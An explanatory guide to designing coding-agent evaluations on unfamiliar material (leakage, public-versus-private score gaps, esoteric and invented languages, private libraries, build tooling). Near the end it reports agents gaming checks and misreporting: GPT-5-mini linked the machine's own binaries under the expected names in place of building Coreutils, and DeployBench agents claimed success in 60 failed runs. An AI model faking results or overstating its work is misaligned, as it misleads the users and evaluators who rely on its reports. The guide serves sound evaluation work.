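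An agent can also find the answer during the test. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks, using either the task's identifier or a phrase from its description. In 35 of the searches, a page about the task appeared in the top ten results, and seven searches led directly to solution information. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* counters this with tasks whose prompts can't be found by searching the web. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead cut off network access, hid later commits and kept the reference solution in a directory the agent couldn't read. A builder should do the same even with private tasks, because the agent could still find a solution left in the test environment.

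### The public-private audit

Jarmak recommends measuring the effect of exposure by running the same agent on a public suite and on a comparable set that nobody has released. For model m,

inflation gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control).

Jarmak calls the unreleased tasks the "matched control", whereas the controls in the shift gap are the familiar tasks. Both calculations subtract the result on unfamiliar tasks from the result on familiar ones.

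The model, scaffold, prompt, tools, retry rules and grading must stay fixed. The tasks should match on language, repository size, style of request, expected patch size, dependencies, and how much the agent must search before editing. Jarmak also advises checking that individual pairs make sense to an engineer and that the result holds after the worst pairs are removed. Both sets need repeated runs, since an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

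Even a well-matched gap combines several effects. The model may have trained on the solutions, or it may only have learned the repositories and their conventions. The agent's developers may also have kept whichever changes raised its public score, which can inflate that score without changing the model's weights.

SWE-bench Pro illustrates how much the matching matters. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and its commercial set has 276 from 18 private repositories belonging to startups. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reported in its announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), that GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public set to 14.9% on the commercial set, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The paper's tables give the same figures, except that GPT-5's public-set score is 23.3%, at medium reasoning effort.

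If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and we treat all tasks as independent, the 95% interval extends

1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/731 + p₂(1 − p₂)/276]

on either side of the gap. Using the paper's scores:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 4.9 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 3.2 to 13.6 |
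| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | −0.5 to 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | −1.4 to 4.0 |

With the announced 23.1%, GPT-5's medium-effort gap would be 8.2 ± 5.2 points, which also excludes zero. Opus 4.1's gap does not.

The public scores in the table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, including the 22.7% that Scale AI compares with the commercial result. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard also lists public runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% in those runs and 17.6% in the limited ones. Its commercial score was 9.1%, so using the 250-turn public score by mistake would increase the gap from 8.5 points to 33.6.

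GPT-5's gap doesn't show that exposure raised its public score, although Scale described the commercial results as a more realistic measure of generalisation. The two sets share no repositories, and some models solved over half the tasks in one public repository while every model solved under a tenth in another. A different choice of startups might therefore have produced a different gap. Tasks from one repository also tend to succeed or fail together, so the intervals above are probably too narrow. If the copyleft licences worked as intended, the public tasks may not have been very familiar either, in which case the gap would understate the effect of exposure. A better comparison would use the benchmark's held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale built to mirror the public set and keeps private to test for overfitting later.

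Newer models show gaps too. On Scale Labs' public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9%. A third-party copy of Scale's commercial results, at wombatech.pages.dev, lists them at 43.4% and 47.1%, which reverses their order. With the published margins of error, the gap is 15.7 ± 7.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 ± 7.1 points for Opus 4.6, assuming each model ran under the same conditions on both sets.

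### Comparing two agents' gaps

When the two sets can't be matched exactly, it often helps to compare how much two agents lose. If agent A scores C_A on the familiar tasks and U_A on the unfamiliar ones, and likewise for agent B, the difference between their gaps is

D = (C_A − U_A) − (C_B − U_B).

Suppose the commercial tasks are simply harder, and this lowers every agent's score by five points. Subtracting one agent's gap from the other's cancels those five points and leaves the extra loss of one agent relative to the other.

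For GPT-5 at medium effort and Opus 4.1, D is 3.5 points with an interval of about ±7.5. The data therefore don't show that GPT-5 lost more than Opus 4.1, even though only GPT-5's own gap has an interval that excludes zero. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, D is 10.9 ± 9.9, which is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 lost more. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would usually give a narrower interval. Even a precise D wouldn't identify the cause, because GPT-5.4 might just be better at the languages in the public set.

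The cancellation also assumes that extra difficulty lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points, which fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. GPT-4o lost only 1.3 points, the smallest loss in the table, but its public score was only 4.9%. As a share of the public score, Opus 4.1 had the smallest loss at 22%, compared with about 27% for GPT-4o and 36% for GPT-5 at medium effort.

Suppose one agent scores 98% on the controls and 90% on the unfamiliar tasks, while another scores 60% and 52%. Both lose eight points, but the first fails five times as often on the unfamiliar tasks, and the second only 1.2 times as often. Control scores near 100% can also hide how much ability an agent has to spare. A builder should pilot the controls and aim for scores well away from 0% and 100%, then report both scores alongside the gap so that readers can see when the limits of the scale have compressed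 it.

### A record for each task

The builder should record why each task counts as unfamiliar before any agent attempts it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) shows the problem with not keeping such records. About 30 of the 179 repository tasks in its private suite depend on exact internal names, which lowers scores regardless of how hard the work is. Nobody kept the labels identifying those tasks, so the planned analysis of their effect was impossible.

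For the payment rule, the bank's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Change merged in the bank's private repository in March 2026. An engineer rewrote the request and wrote new hidden tests. |
| Exposure date | Never public. First sent to a model provider on 12 May 2026. |
| Scarcity evidence | A search of public code on 4 May 2026 for the language's name and three distinctive keywords found nothing. |
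| Control | The same rule in Python, with the same request and the same 11 test cases. |
| Expected source of difficulty | When two rules conflict, the later one wins. The agent can learn this from existing rule files. |

The request, starting code, tests and solution can become public at different times, so each may need its own exposure date. If the bank records these dates instead of a label such as "unseen", it can check the task against each new model's training cutoff. If engineers later tune the agent's scaffold on the task, the record should include that too.

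The bank can check the agent's work against the expected source of difficulty. If the agent puts the new rule in the wrong order, it failed for the expected reason. If it gets the order right but fails because a test requires a particular variable name, the task needs repair, and the failure shouldn't count towards the gap.

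## Building tasks in unfamiliar programming languages

A builder can make code unfamiliar by using a rare production language, an esoteric language, a newly invented language, or a private library in a language the agent already knows. Rare production languages include in-house ones, such as a bank's rule language. Esoteric languages are also working languages, but their designers deliberately made them strange, usually as a joke or a puzzle.

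| Material | What it isolates | Resemblance to real work |
|---|---|---|
| Rare production language | Not much on its own, because the language usually comes with its own tools, libraries and business rules | Very close |
| Esoteric language | Whether an agent can work out strange rules and apply them to short problems | Distant, since nobody ships products in these languages |
| Invented language | The effect of particular features, because the builder decides what to keep and what to remove | Moderate if it resembles an in-house language |
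| Private library in a familiar language | Knowledge of functions and their conventions, with the syntax held constant | Close, since many companies have such libraries |

A fairly rare language can still be familiar to a model. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) point out that frontier models remain accurate in languages such as Rust, which have less public code than Python.

### EsoLang-Bench

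*EsoLang-Bench* consists of 80 short problems in four tiers of 20. An easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, a medium one for the nth Fibonacci number, a hard one for a check that parentheses balance, and an extra-hard one for the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models have to solve every problem in five languages:

- **Brainfuck** has one-character commands that move along a tape of cells and change the numbers in them.
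- **Befunge-98** places its commands on a grid, and execution can travel in four directions.
- **Whitespace** ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs take the form of plays, in which the nouns and adjectives of the dialogue stand for numbers.

Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub repositories by topic tag in May 2026 to show that these languages are scarce. They found 684,596 repositories for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Python repositories were therefore between 340 and over 60,000 times more common than those for the other languages. These ratios are rough, because tagging is optional and some repositories tagged "whitespace" probably have nothing to do with the language. Sharma and colleagues instead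 counted files in a public collection of code and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files.

Each problem has six tests, and a program must match the expected output byte for byte on all six. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79.

For the esoteric versions, Sharma and Chopra prompted five models in five ways. The simplest prompt contained only the language's documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. The other three methods let a model revise its program up to five times after seeing how the program ran. In the first, the model revised alone. In the second, it took advice from another model acting as critic. The third split the work into planning, coding and criticism.

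GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when revising alone. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, and none solved a problem above the easy tier in any of the five languages. Providing three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Without examples or revisions, GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% to 8.8% when it had eight attempts at each problem instead of one.

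GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs often ran but printed the wrong output. Every Whitespace program failed before it started, because the models kept adding visible characters, such as an introductory sentence or Markdown code fences.

The Python results show that the problems are easy for these models, but not that scarcity caused the collapse, because Brainfuck is also laborious to write. Sharma and Chopra reply that models now succeed at olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. This reply is weak, since a hard proof and a very long program without variable names are hard in different ways. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language.

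### The same problems with an interpreter

In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues gave the same 80 problems to coding agents in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, in a fixed order, and its files stayed in the workspace from one problem to the next. It could edit files, use a shell, and run its programs any number of times on inputs it chose. For each problem, it could submit up to three programs to the six tests, whose inputs and expected outputs were hidden.

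| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The counts are problems solved out of 80. Sharma and colleagues repeated every session twice, and no count varied by more than two problems.

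In *EsoLang-Bench*, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved no Whitespace problems and at most 5 Brainfuck problems. In the later test, it solved 80 Whitespace problems and 79 Brainfuck problems. The earlier test required the model to give the finished program as its answer, start afresh on every problem, and revise at most five times. In the later test, agents could experiment freely, keep helper code for later problems, and have a script write the program for them. The earlier test was easier in one respect, because models that revised alone saw all six test inputs with their expected outputs and could in principle have written a program that only recognised those inputs.

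Repeated attempts under one set of rules only show what a model can do under those rules. This weakens Sharma and Chopra's earlier description of the low scores as "a real capability ceiling", which they based partly on the fact that repeated attempts barely helped. The effect of the rules is clearest in Whitespace, where a model that types its answer into a reply tends to add visible characters, but a script can write exactly the right spaces and tabs. Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line script to do this before attempting the first problem.

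The new conditions didn't help every agent. Kimi K2.5 had solved 79 of the 80 problems in Python, yet it solved only 4 in Brainfuck with unlimited runs. (The agentic study's configuration lists its model identifier as kimi-k2-thinking, so the two Kimi results may come from different models.)

GPT-5.4 xhigh missed only one of its 320 problems, so these four languages can't distinguish it from a stronger agent under the same rules. A builder testing newer models would need longer problems or stricter conditions.

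### Writing a program that writes the program

The strongest agents often used metaprogramming instead of writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by hand. Without being prompted to, they wrote programs in a familiar language that generated source code in the unfamiliar one.

A simple task can become hard in an unfamiliar language. Adding two integers takes one line of Python, but a Brainfuck cell holds only a number from 0 to 255, and the input "57" arrives as two characters with the codes 53 and 55. The program has to turn characters into digits, handle minus signs, carry from one digit to the next, and turn the result back into characters, all without named variables or functions.

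Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte program, which failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked its position on the tape, reserved cells for each number, and stored numbers as separate decimal digits with a sign. With this library it generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. The agent reused the library for later problems.

A small piece of Brainfuck shows what such a library does. To add the value in cell 3 to cell 0, starting from cell 0, one writes

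`>>>[-<<<+>>>]`

This moves three cells to the right, then repeatedly subtracts one there and adds one to cell 0, until cell 3 is empty. A Python function can produce the same code:

```python
def add(source, target):
    move_to(source); emit("[-")
    move_to(target); emit("+")
    move_to(source); emit("]")
```

Here `emit` adds text to the Brainfuck program, and `move_to` tracks the current cell and adds the right number of arrows. If the agent later moves the source value from cell 3 to cell 4, it changes one number and regenerates the program. In a handwritten program, it would have to correct the arrows everywhere, and one missing arrow could break everything after it.

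Agents can write generators in familiar languages other than Python. Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python generators, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79, 77 and 79, respectively. In Shakespeare, the strong agents could write programs directly, so generators mattered much less.

### Removing the generators, or handing them over

To test whether generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. Both also scored much lower in Befunge-98. But the restriction removed the agents' entire shell, which may have made it harder to test many inputs quickly, so some of the drop could be unrelated to generators.

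Across the two studies, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 5 Brainfuck problems when allowed up to five revisions, 29 as an agent writing the code directly, and 79 as an agent allowed to use generators. The prompts and software also differed, so these results don't come from a single controlled experiment, but they suggest that execution feedback and a persistent workspace help considerably and that generators help even more.

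Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. They gave three of these agents written advice, drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's successful session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, and test zero and negative values. In another condition, the agents also got a small library of working helper code that contained no solved problems.

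| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 52 more problems when it was given the helper code, but no more when it was only told about the strategy. The Befunge-98 results are harder to interpret because the only helper code for that language was a simulator, and the agents already had a working interpreter. Perhaps debugging was easier with a simulator that GPT-5.4 mini could change and call from its own scripts, but nobody tested this.

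On the Brainfuck tasks, Sonnet 4.6 with the helper code matched Opus 4.6 without it, so a few files in the workspace can matter as much as the choice of model. If the bank's engineers already have a library that generates rule files, leaving it out of the test repository would make the agent look worse than it would be at work. Adding a library that the bank doesn't have would make the agent look better than it would be at work.

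Sharma and colleagues also limited local runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem and compared the results with unlimited runs. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both. More feedback seems to help mainly agents that already have a workable approach.

Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used, so it didn't win simply by writing more. The token counts come from ordinary sessions, however, and don't show what a larger token budget would have done for either agent.

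### Does generated code count as knowing the language?

An agent that has to write a generator to produce Brainfuck may still have learned the language, because the generator only works if the agent has the rules right, including what happens when a cell goes past 255 and where the pointer stands after a loop. Similarly, people who write compilers usually know the machine's instructions very well, even though they rarely write long programs in them.

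Still, a generator lets an agent avoid much of what programmers mean by knowing a language. Each of the 80 problems starts from an empty file, so the agent doesn't have to read anyone else's code, find a mistake in it, or make a small change without disturbing the rest.

Whether it matters that an agent generates code with a script instead of writing it directly depends on what the suite is for. If a bank only needs new rules that run correctly, generated rule files are fine, provided the generator goes into the repository with them. If staff have to read and edit those files later, a reviewer would be right to reject thousands of characters where ten lines would do. A researcher measuring how well a model writes the language itself should use the score from tasks where the model writes the code directly. To forecast an agent's performance at work, the builder should allow generators wherever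 the company using the agent would.

Most of the bank's requests probably concern existing rule files, so the suite should contain many edits to existing files. A request to change one condition in a 300-line file, with tests for the other rules, gives a generator little advantage. Such a task also resembles the job more closely than writing 80 small programs from scratch.

### The right algorithm in the wrong code

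Esoteric languages are extremely awkward to use as well as unfamiliar, while an invented language gives the builder more control. In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) designed PyLang, which looks much like JavaScript but has no `for` loops, classes or standard library. Programmers have to write their own code to sort a list or turn the text "57" into a number. Because the language was new, no existing model could have trained on it.

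They tested models on 352 programming problems in PyLang and Python. The PyLang prompt included a full specification of the language, and in the main comparison it also had short code samples and a rule about indexing. The models couldn't run their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58.0% of the problems in PyLang and 87.5% in Python. It solved 112 problems only in Python and 8 only in PyLang, so the shift gap is

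(112 − 8) / 352 ≈ 29.5 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 35.

Another model then compared the two programs for each of the 112 problems. It classed 75% of the PyLang failures as faulty implementations and 16% as cases where Sonnet had chosen a different algorithm. It left the rest unclassified. In 21 cases, Sonnet had written a double index such as `grid[i][j]`, which PyLang doesn't support. On a separate check of 50 pairs, the judging model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94% of the time.

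Missing features explain only part of the gap. On the 238 problems that hardly needed Python's built-in functions, Sonnet's score was still 28 points lower in PyLang. A familiar-looking language may encourage some mistakes, since models kept using `for` loops after the specification ruled them out.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.5% of the PyLang problems with only the specification, 40.3% with the code samples added, and 58.0% with the indexing rule added as well. The first figure alone mostly measures how well a programmer works from a manual without examples, a situation that is unusual in a company with an existing codebase.

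An agent with an interpreter would probably do better still, because an unsupported index causes an error as soon as the program runs. GPT-5.4 solved 51.1% of the PyLang problems without an interpreter, while GPT-5.4 xhigh had an interpreter and solved nearly everything in four much stranger languages. The problems differed, and the reasoning settings may have too, but PyLang's gap is still a poor basis for predicting how agents will perform.

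Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also trained smaller open models on 2,250 problems with solutions in both PyLang and Python. Qwen 32B learned PyLang's syntax much faster than it learned to write working programs in the language. Training on the PyLang solutions almost eliminated its syntax errors and raised its score from 7.4% to 47.2%, but the same model scored 63.6% in Python after training on the Python solutions.

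### Private libraries in a familiar language

Tasks can also use familiar syntax with new functions. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks around ndonnx and 187 around numba-cuda, two Python libraries that appeared in 2024. They chose models whose training data was unlikely to include the relevant versions.

In one condition, the prompt described every library function that the solution needed. This removed the need to find the right documentation, but scores remained low. On the numba-cuda tasks, LLaMA 3.1 70B rose from 35.9% to 44.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 30.0% to 39.0%. None of the four models solved half of the tasks in either set on the first attempt.

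The errors were often ordinary. In one case, the documentation required at least one input to a multiplication function to be an ndonnx array, but the model passed in raw values. In another, the model supplied one argument to a function that needed three. Both mistakes produce an error message at runtime. An agent could read that message and try again, but Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the models could use the documentation. The models are also old, so these scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

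Some models solved tasks by writing the library's functionality themselves instead of using the library. If the suite is supposed to test knowledge of the library, the hidden tests need to detect this. They can record which functions the program calls, or require a result that only the library can produce. If the company cares only about behaviour, a working substitute might be acceptable, although a maintainer might not want a second version of the company's payment code.

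Both libraries are public, so they only stand in for private ones until models train on them.

### Building the suite

If the bank builds its 40 tasks in the rule language, the specification should contain the manual and a selection of existing rule files, as a new employee would receive. The PyLang results show how much the examples matter, so the bank should finalize this material before any agent attempts the tasks. Someone who doesn't know the language should then try a few tasks using only the specification and the interpreter. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that one author wrote solutions to most of its problems this way, which shows that those problems can be solved without other information.

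The bank should also run every example in the manual. A sample Shakespeare program in *EsoLang-Bench* contains the line "You are 72.", but the language guide in the agentic study describes that exact line as invalid. An agent could therefore fail because the documentation it followed was wrong.

The agent and the grader should use the same version of the interpreter, but the grader needs its own copy that the agent can't change. The interpreter should stop endless loops (Sharma and colleagues allowed 10 million steps per run) and report errors clearly. It also has to be fast enough for repeated use, or the test will partly measure waiting time. For an invented language, the builder has to write the interpreter. PyLang's has three parts, which split the text into symbols, arrange the symbols into a tree, and execute the tree.

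The matched controls in Python should be harder than the Python problems in *EsoLang-Bench*, all of which the best models solve.

If the rule language lacks many of Python's features, a version of the tasks in restricted Python is worth adding. This version should allow only the features that the rule language has, with an automatic check to reject anything else. Suppose an agent solves 75% of the tasks in ordinary Python, 60% in restricted Python and 40% in the rule language. Then about 15 points of the 35-point gap come from missing features, and about 20 from the language itself. This split is approximate because restricted Python is also slightly unfamiliar.

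The hidden tests should be new and stay private. The agentic study used tests from the public *EsoLang-Bench* dataset, so they were publicly available even though they were hidden from the agent's workspace. Six tests per problem is also rather few. The bank's tests should cover empty inputs, zero, negative amounts, very large amounts and conflicts between rules. After a failed submission, the agent should learn at most how many tests it passed. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026.

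Finally, the bank has to decide which tools to permit. To forecast how the agent will perform at work, the bank should give it the tools it will have there, including any existing rule-file generators. A separate run can require the agent to write rule files directly. That run should block only the tools that could generate the file, and keep the interpreter and a convenient way to run many tests, because a lower score might otherwise reflect the loss of ordinary testing tools. The rule-language tasks and their Python controls should have the same limits on runs, time and tokens.

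Whether files persist between tasks also matters. In the agentic study, a library written for the fourth problem could help with the next 76, so the 80 results weren't independent. Starting each task in a clean workspace keeps the results independent and easier to analyse. A persistent workspace is more realistic if the bank's agents will keep their files at work, but the bank needs to repeat whole sessions to see how much the results vary. In either case, the bank should save the agent's scripts along with the submitted rule files, so that a reviewer can see which files the agent wrote directly and which it generated with a script.

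## Testing unfamiliar build tools and environments

An agent can write the right code and still fail to turn it into a running program. Suppose the bank has a small C program called `receipts`, which compresses payment receipts with a common library called zlib. Building it takes up to five steps:

1. **Dependency resolution** finds a suitable version of zlib and installs it.
2. **Configuration** checks which compiler and libraries the machine has and plans the build.
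3. **Compilation** translates each source file into machine code.
4. **Linking** connects those pieces to each other and to zlib, producing an executable file, or binary.
5. **Packaging** puts the binary and its settings into a file that other machines can install.

Python projects mostly skip compilation and linking, but they still need the right packages in compatible versions.

Most coding benchmarks ship each task in a container, an isolated copy of a working system with the dependencies already installed, so an agent that fixes a Django bug never has to install Django. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* that these benchmarks therefore don't test environment setup.

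That may not matter to the bank. If its engineers start the agent on machines where everything already builds, the suite should do the same, with the in-house build tool as the unfamiliar part. If they want the agent to get an old project working on a new machine, the suite should start from a bare machine. A suite that includes both jobs should report their results separately.

### Benchmarks that leave the build to the agent

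In *CompileBench*, Grabowski (2025) gave 19 models a terminal and the source code of open-source projects, and asked them to produce working binaries. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *CompileBench*, reports the results from the benchmark's launch in September 2025, which are now dated: Claude Opus 4.1 solved all 15 tasks within three attempts, and the next best models solved 93%.

Two other benchmarks have almost the same name. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark is also called BuildBench, tests whether agents can compile ordinary C and C++ projects. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Build-bench, which contains packages that build on one processor architecture and fail on another. The architectures are x86-64, which most PCs and servers use, and ARM64, which phones and recent Macs use.

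More recent work covers the whole setup. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and has to make one of the paper's experiments run. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a setup agent that reuses fixes from earlier projects, and *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar agent and a benchmark, AES-Bench.

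| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompileBench | 15 builds | 19 | The binary passes checks on its version and behaviour | 100% in three attempts |
| BuildBench | 148 C/C++ projects | 6 with the main agent | Every expected binary exists | 67.6% |
| Cross-architecture Build-bench | 268 packages | 7 | The package rebuilds on a public build service within three rounds of repair | 63.19% towards ARM64, 29.52% towards x86-64 |
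| DeployBench | 51 research projects | 5 | A hidden program runs a small version of the experiment | 51.0% |
| SetupX's test set | 100 Python projects | 1, in eight systems | Two model reviewers find no failure caused by the setup | 92% |
| AES-Bench | 112 projects in nine languages | Open models | A model judges that the test suite ran to completion | 75.0% |

The percentages aren't comparable because the success criteria differ too much. The often-quoted 63.19% also covers only the packages that failed on ARM64, of which GPT-5 repaired 103 of 163. It repaired only 31 of the 105 that failed on x86-64, so it repaired half of the 268 overall. All these results predate the strongest current models, so they are more useful for learning how to build tasks than for estimating what agents can do.

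### Six conditions to vary

| Condition | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| Build system | CMake, a widely used tool | The bank's in-house tool |
| Toolchain age | Code and compiler from the same period | Code from 2011 with a current compiler |
| Architecture | x86-64 | ARM64 |
| Documentation | Complete build instructions | Missing or faulty instructions |
| Declared dependencies | The project lists every package it needs | The list omits one |
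| Package source | The public package index | A private server that needs configuring |

As elsewhere in the suite, a task should change only one of these at a time. In CompileBench, 96% of first attempts at a standard build of curl, a program that fetches web pages, succeeded. The rate fell to 2% for a static ARM64 build. A static binary contains its own copies of the libraries, while a dynamic one loads them from the machine when it starts. Opus 4.1, the only model to succeed, needed 36 commands to download four libraries, compile each for ARM64 and link them all into curl. This task changes both the architecture and the linking method, and it adds a lot of work. Harbor's *compilebench* page also lists `coreutils` and `coreutils-static`, which seem to differ only in linking. For curl, a suite builder would need to add a dynamic ARM64 version and a static x86-64 version to separate the two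 effects.

The cross-architecture results have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are better at moving packages to ARM64 than to x86-64 because the industry has mostly moved in that direction, giving them more examples to learn from. This is plausible, but the two directions use different packages, and those that failed on x86-64 may just be harder to fix.

Documentation greatly affects how many projects an agent can build. On BuildBench, an agent using o3-mini built 48.0% of the projects when it started from the README alone, and 68.2% when Zhang and colleagues added the developers' build instructions to the prompt. For 39 of the 148 projects, those instructions were outside the repository. An evaluation designer who deletes documentation therefore has to check that the agent can still find the necessary facts.

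Faulty documentation is easier to test under controlled conditions. Kuang and colleagues used models to insert realistic errors, such as a wrong version number, into working READMEs from 323 projects. They kept an error only if a weak model failed to set up the project with the faulty README but got past the affected step once the error was corrected. They didn't use a strong model for this check because it might silently fix the error. The original README serves as a matched control for each faulty one, though the error may not affect a strong agent's results.

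Getting old code to run can require real programming. DeployBench includes SILT, a storage system from 2011 that relies on features since removed from the libraries it uses. GPT-5.4 Mini swapped some old names for new ones, got stuck and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file, changed eight other files and got SILT running.

A suite builder can easily create an undeclared dependency by deleting one package from the project's dependency list and making sure the machine doesn't already have it. In one of the cross-architecture tasks, GPT-5 worked out from a failed build's log which Python packages were missing, added them to the package's specification, and succeeded in the second round.

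Very large projects such as the LLVM compiler are poorly suited to isolating any of these conditions, because their size also makes tasks harder.

### One project, two build tools

In the bank's task, `receipts` uses CMake in the familiar version and Brick, the bank's in-house tool (invented for this example), in the unfamiliar one. A developer added `digest.c`, which uses an OpenSSL library to compute a fingerprint of each receipt, but forgot to update the build file. Linking fails with an "undefined reference" error, and the agent has to repair the build.

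The correct CMake file is:

```cmake
cmake_minimum_required(VERSION 3.20)
project(receipts C)
find_package(ZLIB REQUIRED)
find_package(OpenSSL REQUIRED)
add_executable(receipts main.c archive.c digest.c)
target_link_libraries(receipts PRIVATE ZLIB::ZLIB OpenSSL::Crypto)
```

The correct Brick file is:

```text
program receipts
  sources main.c archive.c digest.c
  system  zlib openssl-crypto
```

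In both versions, the developer left out `digest.c` and the OpenSSL library. The C code, compiler, library versions, request and hidden tests are the same. The suite's builder can confirm that the two builds are equivalent by making both tools print their compiler commands and comparing the source files, options and libraries. The Brick version must not contain the old CMake file, or the agent could use that instead.

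The agent can also avoid Brick altogether by calling the compiler itself:

`cc main.c archive.c digest.c -lz -lcrypto -o receipts`

This produces a correct binary, but the next engineer who runs `brick build receipts` still gets the same error. The grader should therefore delete the agent's binary and run the Brick command itself.

As with the rule language, the agent should get the manual and some existing build files. This repair is probably too easy, because a strong agent would almost always succeed with CMake and might well guess the Brick syntax. A better pair would have several components, or a library that only some machines need.

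### What counts as a working build

The simplest grader checks a command's exit code, which is zero when the command reports no error. A zero exit code is weak evidence of success if the agent chose the command. In a DeployBench task based on AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a small test with a toy model. The test passed and the agent declared success, but the AdaLoRA paper's experiment crashed because a package was missing.

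A general search for errors isn't enough either. The DeployBench grader first scans the logs for crashes, missing dependencies and compilation errors, then checks for the outputs that the particular experiment should produce. Of 181 failed runs, 99 passed the general scan and failed only the specific check. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In 102 of the failed runs the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it had reported success.

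Checking that a binary exists is also a weak test, because a failed build can leave intermediate files behind, or a bundled library may build when the main program doesn't. On BuildBench, an older rule-based tool called GHCC left at least one binary in 30.2% of the projects but produced every expected binary in 10.1%. For the best agent, the figures were 85.2% and 67.6%. Zhang and colleagues identify the expected binaries by file name, which is much stricter but doesn't show that the binaries work.

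An agent can also produce the expected filenames without building the program. When GPT-5-mini couldn't compile a 2003 version of the GNU Coreutils, a set of basic commands for listing and copying files, it created links with the expected names that pointed to the machine's own copies. Grabowski's checks caught this. The linked commands would have listed and copied files correctly, so a behaviour test has to include something that only the requested build would do. For curl, CompileBench checks that the version matches the source code and that the program can fetch a web page.

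A working binary may not be what the user asked for. When asked for a static ARM64 binary, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a valid ARM64 binary that wasn't static. On a machine with the right libraries, it would behave identically to a static one. A grader can check both the architecture and the linking method with the standard `file` command, but needs an ARM64 machine or an emulator to test the binary's behaviour.

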